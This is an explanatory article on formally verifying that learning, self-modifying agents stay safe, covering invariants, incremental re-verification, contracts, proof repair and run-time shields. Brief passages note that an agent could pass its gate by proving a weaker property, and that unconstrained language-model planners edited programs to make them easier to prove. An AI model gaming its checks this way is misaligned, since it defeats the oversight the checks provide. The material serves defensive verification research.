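# Formal verification of safety properties for learning agents that modify their own code

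## What does it mean to prove that a learning, self-modifying agent is safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its designers require. Testing, the more common method, checks the program only on some inputs, while a proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to try. The designers must first write a specification, a precise formal statement of what the program must or must not do. They then produce a proof of conformance, which shows that the program meets the specification under stated assumptions and is detailed enough for a machine to check line by line.

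Most verified software stays as its designers left it, but a learning agent's behaviour changes with what it encounters after deployment, and some proposed agents would also rewrite their own code. This makes safety difficult to prove, because a proof about the agent as released may not hold for later versions.

### Where the question came from

Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave an early statement of the worry in *The First Law of Robotics*. They described a "softbot" (a software robot) that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. They argued that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody had a credible way of making them safe.

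Weld and Etzioni proposed a type of constraint called dont-disturb, which specifies a condition that none of the agent's actions may make false. For the softbot, the condition might be that every file is either on tape or still on the disk. Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it tests the action's effects against each constraint. If deleting a file would break the condition, the planner can archive the file first, or it can refuse the action and look for another way to free up space. Weld and Etzioni also considered requiring the agent to prove each action harmless before taking it. They found this more general scheme elegant but set it aside as computationally intractable. Even their simpler scheme assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, causes every change itself and can predict exactly what each action will do. The planner's code also stays the same throughout.

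Two decades later, the proposals had moved on to agents whose code does change. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed ways to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains) from doing catastrophic harm. In one proposal, which they credit to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AGI would have to prove formally, before modifying itself, that the change preserves its goals. It could also have to prove that the changed version still follows the rule of proving before modifying. Without this second proof, a single permitted change could delete the rule, and every later change would go unchecked. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the task might be impossible but recommended attempting it anyway, as "the only way of achieving high confidence" in a system's safety.

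Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) brought the same concern to a much wider audience in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the basis of an open letter that drew nearly 7,000 signatures. They listed verifying systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times in a row, as a long-term research problem, and warned that results in mathematical logic might be an obstacle. Opinion on whether proof is the *only* route to high confidence was less settled than Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict suggests. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the research priorities, allows that the best route for large, complex systems may instead be the methods and standards of software engineering.

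The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky founded, still wanted proofs but expected less of them. Its 2014 account treats a formal proof about an AGI only as especially strong probabilistic evidence, because the proof's assumptions are themselves uncertain. It also narrows what needs to be proved. An agent that rewrites itself could occasionally make mistakes in object recognition, but its designers would want strong assurance about its core decision-making, especially the module that approves changes to its code. A proof about that covers much less than a proof about everything the agent does, and it's easier to see how one might begin.

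### A cart on eleven cells

Russell and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A very small agent is enough to show how a proof about an agent works.

A cart moves along a row of cells numbered 0 to 10. It starts at cell 0, where a wall stops it from going any further left. Cell 10 is a drop. At each step a sensor reads either "clear" or "blocked", and the program looks up a step in a table: a whole number from −2 to +2, with negative numbers meaning left. The cart learns by rewriting entries in this table, always with numbers from the same range. At cells 0 to 7 it takes whatever step the table gives. At cells 8 and 9 the program caps the step at 9 minus the cart's position, so that the cart can go at most one cell to the right from cell 8 and cannot go right at all from cell 9. In outline:

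```
step = value from the learned table      (-2 to +2)
if position >= 8:  step = min(step, 9 - position)
position = max(0, position + step)
```

Each sensor reading is a percept, an input that the agent receives from its environment at one step. The history is the full sequence of percepts and actions up to a given step. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action for each history. It must take the history into account, not just the latest percept, because the cart learns. Two carts on the same cell with the same reading may move in opposite directions because different experiences have left different numbers in their tables.

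### Safety and liveness

The specification for the cart is that it never enters cell 10. This is a safety property, a term with a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad event never happens, while a liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, such as the cart reaching cell 9.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (for the cart, a state is its position together with the contents of its table). A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all of its possible runs lie in the set. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

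σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A run that breaks a safety property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. If the cart must never enter cell 10, entering it once breaks the property permanently. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so it is never too late to satisfy P. If the cart must eventually reach cell 9, it may still do so after standing still for a million steps.

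Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Reach cell 9 without ever entering cell 10" combines the liveness property "reach cell 9" with the safety property "never enter cell 10". Separating them is useful because they need different kinds of proof. A liveness proof typically relies on a quantity that keeps decreasing until the good event occurs. A safety proof relies on a condition that always remains true, and is usually simpler. However, a safety proof doesn't show that the agent reaches its goal. A cart whose table entries are all zero, with no learning to change them, satisfies the safety property by staying at cell 0 forever.

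### The proof

The condition that never stops being true is an inductive invariant. Leslie Lamport, who first described safety and liveness in 1977, gives the recipe. To show that a property I always holds, as Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, explains, one looks for a condition Inv such that:

1. Inv is true in every initial state;
2. if Inv is true in some state, it is still true after any step that the program can take from that state;
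3. wherever Inv is true, I is true as well.

For the cart, the condition is "position at most 9". The cart starts at cell 0, which satisfies it. For the second requirement, we assume that the cart's position is at most 9 and consider the two cases for what one step can do.

When the cart is at one of the cells 0 to 7, the program uses the step from the table, which is at most +2. The cart can therefore get no further than cell 7 + 2 = 9.

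When the cart is at cell 8 or 9, the program caps the step at 9 minus the position, so the new position is at most position + (9 − position) = 9.

Steps to the left only lower the position, and the wall stops the cart at 0. So the position is at most 9 after the step too. The third requirement holds because a cart whose position is at most 9 is not in cell 10. By induction, the cart never enters cell 10, however long it runs. The argument holds for every history because it uses only the range of the table's entries, not any sensor reading or particular entry.

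The invariant and the safety property are the same here, which Lamport notes is rarely the case. Suppose that the program turned a stored flag on whenever the cart arrived at cell 8 or 9, turned it off elsewhere, and applied the cap only with the flag on. The cart would be just as safe, but "position at most 9" would no longer be inductive, because it permits a state with the cart at cell 9 and the flag off, from which a step of +1 leads into the drop. The program never gets into that state, but the proof has to rule it out, so the invariant must grow to "position at most 9, and the flag on at cells 8 and 9". Real programs need many such additions, and people get them wrong. Lamport tried a randomised checking method on three specifications he had written years earlier, and none of the invariants he had then believed to be inductive was. Errors like these are the reason for insisting on proofs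 that a machine can check.

### What the proof takes for granted

According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem about an agent states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the cart, ψ is "never enters cell 10". The assumptions φ are that the wall holds, that the cart moves exactly as many cells as the program commands, and that the position stored in the program is the cart's real position. If a wheel slips, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the physical cart. The proof also doesn't show that ψ is what the designers really wanted.

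A safety proof also depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be right for the proof to mean anything. These include the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the hardware, and the specification itself. The list can be long even for celebrated results. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *HYDRA* (2017), which describes a security design built on seL4, lists the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works to its specification and has not been tampered with, and that the kernel's hand-written assembly code and the code that loads the kernel at start-up are correct.

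Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving properties of its parts. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does, provided that the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined. But some parts of CompCert must still be trusted. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews where an error could still lead to wrong code, from the formal models of the source and target languages to how the compiler calls external algorithms.

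Whatever finds the proof, however, can stay outside the trusted base. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) reports a large computer search whose algorithm nobody needs to trust, because a separate program with its own machine-checked proof confirms the certificate that the search produces. The same arrangement is attractive for an agent that modifies itself. The agent may look for a proof by any method, even an unreliable one, as long as a small checker that it cannot alter determines whether the proof is valid. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, cites the computer scientist Pollack for the point that a proof checker's source code can be compact and readable. Pollack separates the formal question of whether a proof is logically correct from the informal question of whether the theorem means what people take it to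 mean, which no checker can answer.

### Three kinds of change

An agent that runs for any length of time changes constantly, and most of the changes do no harm to a proof.

*New data in memory.* When the cart moves from cell 3 to cell 5, its stored position changes too. Every program changes its data this way, and the proof already allows for it because the second requirement on an invariant covers what happens when the state changes.

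*New learned parameters under fixed code.* Learned parameters are stored values that learning changes while the code that reads them stays the same. In the cart they are the table entries, and in a neural network they would be the connection weights. When learning changes a +1 in the table to a +2, the cart may behave very differently, but the proof still holds because it covers every table whose entries are at most +2. If learning could write a +3, the first case would fail, since 7 + 3 = 10. The proof therefore depends on the code preventing learning from writing any entry above +2.

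*New code.* The agent replaces some of its instructions, such as the line with the cap. The proof was about the old instructions, so someone has to check whether any of it applies to the new ones.

Whether a change counts as new parameters or as new code depends on how the program uses the stored values. If the cart's program executed table entries as commands instead of adding them to a position, learning a new entry would amount to writing new code, even if the designers called the entry a parameter.

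An agent's successor is the program it becomes, or builds, through a code change. The gate is the check that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a change that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, but it would reject even a new program that simply parks the cart at cell 0. A gate that accepts everything is complete but provides no protection.

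Making a safety test both sound (it rejects every unsafe change) and complete (it accepts every safe one) takes a lot of computation. Weld and Etzioni ran into this problem with their 1994 softbot, which tested planned actions rather than code changes. For some actions whose details the planner had not yet settled, the harm test could reject a safe plan. They accepted that their planner might miss some safe plans, since it stayed sound, and they believed that making the test complete again would take exponential time in the worst case.

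## Why can one code change void a proof, and when is no new proof needed?

A proof about a program rests on certain facts about its code, and an edit can void the proof only by changing one of those facts. The proof that the cart never enters cell 10 uses five of them:

- the cart starts at cell 0;
- no table entry is above +2;
- the cap applies from cell 8 onwards;
- the cap limits the step to 9 minus the position;
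- the new position is the old position plus the step, or 0 if the wall stops the cart.

Suppose the designers, or the cart itself, raise the largest step to +3 to make the cart faster. This breaks the proof's case for cells 0 to 7, because 7 + 3 = 10, and the cart can now drive into the drop. Starting the cap at cell 7 instead of cell 8 restores both the proof and the cart's safety. The uncapped cells are then 0 to 6, from which the cart can get no further than 6 + 3 = 9, and the old argument about the cap applies unchanged to cells 7 to 9.

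The order of these two edits matters if a gate checks them one at a time. If the cap moves first, the intermediate program is safe. Raising the step first produces a program that can drive into the drop, so a sound gate has to reject that edit even though the next one would have made the program safe.

Now suppose the edit changes the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience shifts a table entry. The cart may then take quite different paths, but none of the five facts involves the learning rate. The proof still holds, provided the code still keeps every entry in range after each update. If the designers had left out that range check and argued instead that small updates could never carry an entry past +2, the proof would have depended on the learning rate too.

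An edit can also void a proof without changing how safe the program is. With the original table, starting the cap at cell 5 doesn't change how the cart moves, because the cap allows steps of up to 4, 3 and 2 at cells 5, 6 and 7, and the table's steps there are no larger. But the old proof treats those cells as uncapped, so somebody has to redo the cases.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often code changes break proofs in Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs. They made 458 edited versions of small programs with specifications, each proved in Lean to return the same result as the original on every input, and checked the original proofs, unchanged, against them. Wrapping a program's body in a temporary variable broke no proofs, but moving the body, or one branch of it, into a separate helper function broke most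 of them. On average, only 4.3% of the benchmark's hand-written proofs survived the second kind of edit, as did between 13.3% and 26.8% of the proofs from three AI models that specialise in proving. Almost all of the hand-written proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition, which after the edit is just a call to the helper. The sample is small and easy (46 hand-written proofs, typically about one-line programs), so the percentages may not carry over to larger software.

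If an edited program provably returns the same results as the original, any theorem about the original's results also holds for the edited version and doesn't need a new proof. Mandiga and Li deliberately kept their equality proofs out of the test. An agent would have no reason to exclude such proofs, though Rice's theorem, which a later section covers, rules out a method that recognises every harmless edit.

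### Changes that can never break a proof

For some kinds of edit, one proof done in advance covers every program an agent might edit that way. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) identifies these kinds of edit for a simple type of learning agent. Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, was responding to Weld and Etzioni's call for a credible way to make autonomous agents safe.

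Each of her agents follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed set of states connected by edges. Each edge has a condition that lists the actions that take the agent along it. Before release, a model checker verifies the plan by searching every state it can reach. After release, the agent adapts the plan through small mutations, as an evolutionary algorithm does, and verifies it again after each one. If the check fails, the agent tries a different mutation or repairs the plan another way.

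In Gordon's running example, a lander on another planet works with two rovers. The far rover is either collecting samples or delivering them to the intermediary rover. The intermediary rover is either receiving samples or delivering them to the lander. The lander is transmitting data to Earth, receiving samples or pausing. All three act simultaneously at every time step, and each reacts to what the others have just done. Combining their three plans gives a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states and also 12 joint actions.

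The joint plan must satisfy two properties. First, the intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Gordon calls this an Invariance property, one that forbids certain actions outright, and it is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Second, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. This is a Response property, in which a trigger must eventually lead to a response, and it is a liveness property.

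All of the learning operators (her term for the permitted kinds of mutation) combine four basic moves: deleting an edge, adding an edge, removing actions from an edge's condition (specialising) and adding actions to it (generalising). For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action of transmitting from its plan. Her results for a single plan are as follows.

| Change to the plan | Invariance property | Response property |
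|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge or an action, or specialise a condition | still holds | still holds |
| Move actions to an existing edge out of the same state, or to a loop back to that state | still holds | may fail |
| Generalise a condition | may fail | may fail |
| Add an edge, or move actions to a new edge that leads to another state | may fail | may fail |

Deleting and specialising are safe because they only remove runs. The old plan already permitted every run of the new plan, so a property that held for all the old runs still holds. This is true even of a Response property when the agent deletes an edge on the way from the trigger to the response, though Gordon admits that it may seem wrong at first. The deletion removes the runs that used the edge and doesn't create any others. By the same reasoning, the cart's designers could lower the limit on table entries from +2 to +1 without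 a new proof. The risk is that the agent could prune its plan until nothing useful remains. A plan with no runs satisfies every property, so the learner has to check separately that its plan still permits some behaviour.

Moving actions between edges out of the same state preserves Invariance properties for a different reason. The agent could already take those actions from that state and could already reach the states those edges lead to, so the move makes no forbidden action possible. A Response property can still fail, because the move may let the agent cycle forever without producing the required response. In one of Gordon's examples, action *a* must eventually lead to action *d*. If the agent moves *a* from an edge that leads towards *d* to a loop on its current state, it can repeat *a* forever and never take *d*.

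Fewer of the changes in the table are safe without a check when several agents each edit their own plan. Moving actions between edges of one agent's plan can then let the group reach a joint state it could not reach before, so Invariance properties may fail too. Only deleting and specialising remain safe without a check.

### Checking only what a change can affect

For the remaining operators, Gordon devised incremental algorithms, which re-verify only the parts of the plan that an edit can affect. One of these algorithms checks Invariance properties. It assumes that the old plan satisfied the property and that the edit changes a single entry in one agent's table of next states.

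Take an edit close to one that she discusses. The joint action in question is that the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits. In the original plan, this takes the lander from its transmitting state to its receiving state. The edit makes the lander stay in its transmitting state. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It updates the joint plan. The edit matters only in joint states where the lander is transmitting, and only for one joint action, so 4 of the 144 entries in the joint table need attention.
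2. It picks its starting points, which are those of the 4 joint states that the earlier verification reached. There are 2 of them, and in both the intermediary is receiving. (If the plan could have reached a state with the intermediary delivering and the lander transmitting, the earlier verification would have failed.)
3. From each starting point it follows only the joint action whose outcome has changed. The action itself is harmless, because the intermediary is receiving at that moment.
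4. It looks at where the action now leads. In both cases this is a joint state with both rovers delivering and the lander transmitting. Had the earlier verification covered this state, the algorithm could stop here. It did not, so the search continues.
5. It finds a violation. In the new state the intermediary can only deliver, and the lander may transmit. The property forbids this combination, so the agent has to undo the edit or repair the plan.

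The algorithm can skip everything else because a change to one step affects only that step and later ones. In the worst case, the edit means the whole joint plan must be searched again, and the incremental search takes as long as a full one.

### The half-billion-fold speed-up

Gordon timed her algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents. In the larger experiments, each agent's plan had 45 states, so there were 45³ = 91,125 joint states. The times below are averages over 30 runs on a Sun workstation.

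| Edit and property | Full re-verification | General incremental method | Specialised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change any entry, Invariance | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | none |
| Change any entry, Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | none |
| Generalise, Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000003 s | 0.000002 s |
| Generalise, Response | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 0.000006 s |

Years later, in an interview with MIRI, she said that incremental re-verification had been up to half a billion times faster on a plan that was "tiny" by real-world standards. Her figure agrees with the last row of the table, where 2,871 seconds divided by 6 millionths of a second is about 480 million. Her figure needs several qualifications.

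The specialised test works only for generalising within a single plan and does not search the plan. It compares the actions that the edit adds to an edge with the actions already on it. No added action may be a trigger, and if every action already on the edge counts as a response, every added action must be a response too. An edit that passes is safe, because for every new run there is an old run that used one of the existing actions in place of the added one. But the test rejects many safe edits. In the 45-state experiments it rejected 73% of the edits, and half of all its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon thought this tolerable because an agent could try a long series of edits in the time that full re-verification takes for one. That is reasonable when the edits are random mutations and one is about as good as another, but less so when the agent is trying to make a particular improvement.

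The general incremental method is much closer to what she described to MIRI, which was re-verifying the changed part of the plan and whatever depends on it. In the experiment behind the half-billion figure, it was only about 1.2 times faster than full re-verification, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The full re-verification was also slow because it looked for every violation, finding more than 12,500 per run on average, and each one set off a further search. A gate could avoid this by rejecting an edit at the first violation. In the other Response experiment, where the edits happened to cause no violations, the full check took 0.77 seconds. The edits there were of a different kind, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the slower check spent most of its 48 minutes listing violations.

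For edits that could change any entry, the gain was about 8 times for Response properties and over 200 times for Invariance properties, which is still useful for an agent that has to respond quickly. The plans were small even for the time. Gordon's paper mentions that other researchers had used more efficient techniques to model check a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Gordon told MIRI that she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems and had come to prefer checks at run time.

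Her algorithms handle only one edit at a time, and she left open how to handle batches of edits. They also don't work with plans that involve chance, or with properties that have deadlines. Only the plan can change. The code that executes it, the mutation procedure and the model checker stay fixed, so the theorems don't apply to an agent that rewrites any of them.

### Contracts between components

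In the lander example, the intermediary's plan was safe only because the lander always stopped transmitting once sample receipt had begun, and nobody had written this down as a requirement on the lander. A contract makes such a requirement explicit by stating what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its results. Each component has a local proof that it meets its contract, and the proof about the whole program then uses only the contracts, not the code behind them.

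The cart's program divides naturally into three components:

- The *learner* guarantees that every table entry is between −2 and +2.
- The *limiter* assumes that the position is at most 9 and that the proposed step is at most +2. It guarantees that the position plus the step it returns is at most 9.
- The *mover* guarantees that it adds the returned step to the position and stops at 0.

If the position is at most 9 before a step, the learner's guarantee satisfies the limiter's assumption, and the limiter's guarantee keeps the position at most 9 afterwards. The designers could replace the learner's simple table with a neural network. They would need to prove only that its outputs stay between −2 and +2, which is easy if the last line of the new component clips them to that range. (Proving it from the network's weights alone is much harder, and a later section covers that.) The existing proofs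 for the limiter, the mover and the whole program would still hold.

Some changes to a contract are harmless too. Let A and G be the old assumption and guarantee, and A′ and G′ the new ones. The rest of the program needs no new proof if

A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G,

which means that the new component asks for no more than the old one and delivers no less. A learner that keeps its entries between −1 and +1 qualifies. A learner that allows +3 doesn't, because "at most +3" does not imply "at most +2". The limiter's assumption may then fail, and the limiter needs a new proof and, as we saw, new code.

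An edit that weakens a guarantee therefore affects every component that relied on it, and a thorough redesign of an agent may weaken many guarantees. Contracts also protect only the properties they state. A learner that could write anywhere in memory might overwrite the cap while keeping all its table entries in range. Its contract therefore has to state which parts of memory the learner may change, and its local proof has to show that it changes only those parts.

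The faulty edit to the lander would have failed much sooner with a suitable contract. If the contract had required the lander to leave its transmitting state whenever it transmits while the intermediary receives, checking the lander's own plan would have been enough to reject the edit, without the joint plan.

### Reusing and repairing proofs

If a verifier can identify which proofs an edit might affect, it can keep the others. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does this with checksums, which are short codes computed from text and almost certain to change if the text does. If the checksums of a procedure and everything its proof depends on are unchanged, Dafny reuses the earlier result. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (2014) also describes a related scheme in Why3, a system that can pass proof tasks to several provers. That scheme is meant to preserve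 proofs when either the program or part of the system changes, and it had automatically maintained more than 100 program proofs for over two years.

Keeping old verdicts is risky when the verifier changes. An unchanged checksum shows that the program is the same, but not that the new verifier would accept it. Dafny's designers wanted quick feedback for users and did not try to make their scheme robust against changes to Dafny itself. A self-modifying agent could not ignore such changes so easily. If it replaced its proof checker because the old one had a bug, every stored verdict would be suspect, and the agent could recheck only the proofs it had kept in full.

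When an edit breaks a proof, a tool may be able to repair it. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) defines proof repair as the problem of automatically updating proofs after a change in a program or its specification. *QED at Large* describes two early tools that work from examples. PUMPKIN PATCH compares an old proof with one that already works after the change, and extracts a patch that people can apply to other proofs broken by the same change. Chick uses the programmer's sample edits to determine what to change elsewhere.

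Pumpkin Pi, the tool in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, repairs proofs after a change in how a program represents its data. Suppose the cart stored its distance from the drop, 10 minus the position, instead of its position. Each number determines the other, so anything provable about one version translates into a statement about the other. For four classes of change, Pumpkin Pi can automatically find the translation and prove that the two representations are equivalent.

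Changing a single name can repair a failed proof. When Mandiga and Li tried this, it fixed 51 of the 54 hand-written proofs to which it could apply, and 58 of 85 from the AI models. Like any other program that finds proofs, the repair tool can stay outside the trusted base.

Proofs are harder to repair after edits that change what a program does. According to *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023), many such edits were outside the scope of the earlier algorithm, and the paper extends it to some of them. In the cart example, raising the largest step to +3 makes the theorem false, so no repair can succeed. Moving the cap to cell 7 then makes the theorem true again, but the tool has to find the new division into cases, which amounts to redoing part of the proof. An agent that modifies itself to become more capable will mostly want edits that change its behaviour.

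Tools that adapt proofs to a changed specification are convenient for human engineers, but they also pose a danger. If an agent's gate accepted any valid proof without comparing its specification with the original, the agent could get an unsafe edit approved by proving a weaker property.

### Revising a finite list of rules

The methods so far try to reduce the work of proof. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) also allows only a small, fixed set of edits, but replaces proof with testing. The controller is a finite list of rules with priorities. Diagnostic conditions detect particular failures, and each failure has a corresponding edit that adds a rule, deletes one or changes the priorities. The revised controller must then pass simulations with random seeds or starting conditions reserved for this test.

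The test problem was a simplified business that manages its stock with limited funds. When Garrone removed a rule that smoothed orders, the orders became too volatile, and a single edit repaired the failure. No single edit to the rules could repair the failures caused by a shortage of resources. In other cases an edit helped in part, but the procedure rejected it because the new controller crossed a threshold or broke a guardrail.

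Passing these simulations is evidence only about situations like the ones simulated, despite the word "verification" in the title. A model checker like the one Gordon used searches every state that a plan can reach, so it would find even a failure that occurs in one run out of a million. Garrone's procedure would also struggle with a repair that needs two edits together, such as the cart's larger step and earlier cap, if neither helps alone.

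Rule lists can be simple enough for model checking. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), language models write the rules, and PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, checks them on problem instances the language models did not see while writing. A check that takes longer than 15 minutes counts as a failure to verify. The rules do not change once in use, so there is no edited list to re-verify. In principle, an agent could instead run PRISM after each of Garrone's edits, as long as the rules and the model of their surroundings remain small.

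None of these methods covers an edit to the check itself, such as changing the diagnostic conditions or thresholds in Garrone's procedure, or rewriting the property that the whole program must satisfy in a system of contracts. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its own configuration when its results fail a check. During a run, the model that does the work can never alter the limits on its behaviour, the definition of the check or the thresholds for passing it. A proof-gated agent, described in a later section, could change even its checker, provided it first found a proof in favour of the change.

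## How can one proof cover everything a learning agent might perceive?

Between one code change and the next, a learning agent may run for years on inputs that nobody predicted, and its learned parameters change along the way. A gate checks the agent only when the code changes, so the proof that the gate accepts has to hold for everything the agent might perceive and learn until then. Write h for a history that ends with the latest percept, π for the policy, φ for the environment assumptions and P for the safety property. The claim to prove is:

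for every h that satisfies φ and that π can produce, the action π(h) does not break P, whatever response φ then allows.

What an agent has learned depends on its history, so a claim about all histories covers everything it could learn as well as everything it could perceive.

### Why induction works where enumeration fails

The cart's sensor gives one of two readings at each step, so 100 steps allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different sequences of percepts. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 40 trillion years, and each further step would double the time. The result would cover only the first 100 steps, but the cart runs indefinitely.

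With induction, we check what one step can do from each state instead of checking every sequence, so it doesn't matter how the cart got there. The cart's table has 20 entries, one for each combination of ten cells and two readings. Each entry has five possible values, so there are 5²⁰ (about 10¹⁴) possible tables. Multiplying by the ten positions gives about 10¹⁵ states, which the same computer could go through in about eleven days.

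A small design change can still make checking every state impractical. A second two-valued sensor would double the number of entries to 40 and raise the number of possible tables to about 10²⁸. The cart's proof would not change, because its two cases use only the range of the table's entries. A proof about all histories needs a fact that no experience can change, such as this range, and designers can obtain such a fact in several ways.

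### Proving the property for all parameter values

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, do this for agents built around large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. A planner, itself a language model, writes the agent as a program in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. The program may call other models, whose parameters θ later training can change. The designers supply a condition Φ that valid inputs satisfy and a condition Ψ that the output must meet. Dafny then has to prove that

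for all θ and all x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f_θ(x)),

where f_θ is the agent's program with parameters θ.

Nobody can prove this by analysing a language model's billions of weights. The system instead puts each model call inside a wrapper with its own contract, which works as follows:

1. The wrapper builds a prompt and calls the model.
2. A checker tests the output against the contract. If the output passes, the wrapper returns it.
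3. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and tries again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, an ordinary program that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract.

The proof has two cases, like the cart's. Either the checker passed the output or the fallback produced it. The output meets the contract either way, and neither part of the proof uses θ.

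One task is to recover a formula from noisy data. The result must be at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. The planner wrapped a small neural network in code that always returns a number between two given limits, with a fallback that moves any out-of-range number to the nearest limit. Its first program computed a·x + b, with a and b anywhere between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this program because the result is too small if a and b are both 0.

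The next program computed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, the reverse is true, so x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Since a is at least 1, multiplying by it cannot make either result smaller, so the program meets the specification for every a and d the network could learn. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, and the true formula was √(1.23x), or about 1.11·x^0.5.

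The other tasks are harder to specify completely. In two, the agent adds annotations to Dafny programs so that the verifier can prove them correct, and it must not alter the programs themselves. In two more, it handles retail or airline customers, and every action it takes in the company's systems must comply with company policy. The table compares the full system with a version that runs the same search without the constraints. All figures are percentages.

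| Task | Success with constraints | Success without | Violations without | Fallback produced the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0 | 84.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 89.1 | 79.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Retail customers | 53.6 | 49.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Airline customers | 52.6 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 21.6 |

With the constraints, the system never violated a specification, as the proof requires. More surprisingly, it also succeeded more often. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the planner could no longer take shortcuts, such as editing a program to make it easier to prove. The proof covers only a safety property, however, and the agent still failed nearly half of its customers while complying with every policy.

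Only some of the experiments use "for all θ". The annotation tasks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights outsiders cannot change, and training on the long customer conversations would have cost too much. The team fine-tuned a language model only on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% while violations stayed at zero. These experiments are weak evidence that the method stays useful as a large model keeps learning, though the theorem doesn't depend on them.

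The trusted base includes the checkers that the contracts use, the stated properties of library functions, and the tool that translates verified Dafny into the Python code the team ran. It does not include the planner. A single proof covers any amount of retraining, but each new program the planner writes needs its own proof.

A checker must also be able to test this kind of contract from the input and output of a single call. That works for checking whether a text is a valid program, but not for catching an action that is harmless now yet leaves the agent with no safe action later.

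### Shields that plan ahead

A shield is a small verified component that replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one at run time. The line that caps the cart's step is a simple example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

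In their running example, an agent learns to fill a 100-litre hot-water tank while using little energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Checking only the current water level would not stop the agent from opening the valve at 95 litres. The tank is not overflowing at that point, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres and make it overflow.

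A shield accounts for every observation the designers' model permits by treating safety as a game. In each round, the environment chooses one of these observations, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the specification ever fails. An algorithm for solving such games starts with all the states that satisfy the specification. It deletes any state where some observation would leave the agent with no action leading to a remaining state. Each deletion may mean that other states must be deleted too, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if it leads to one of them.

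For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it can add 6 litres and 99 is the highest level below the limit. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since the tank can then lose at most 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

The winning region is an inductive invariant that the algorithm finds automatically. It contains the starting state (otherwise no shield exists), every permitted action keeps the system inside it, and all its states satisfy the specification. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) similarly defines a safe state as one from which the controller has a strategy that keeps the run safe against every strategy for the environment. The cart can always stand still, so its winning region is cells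 0 to 9, and the cap is a sufficient shield.

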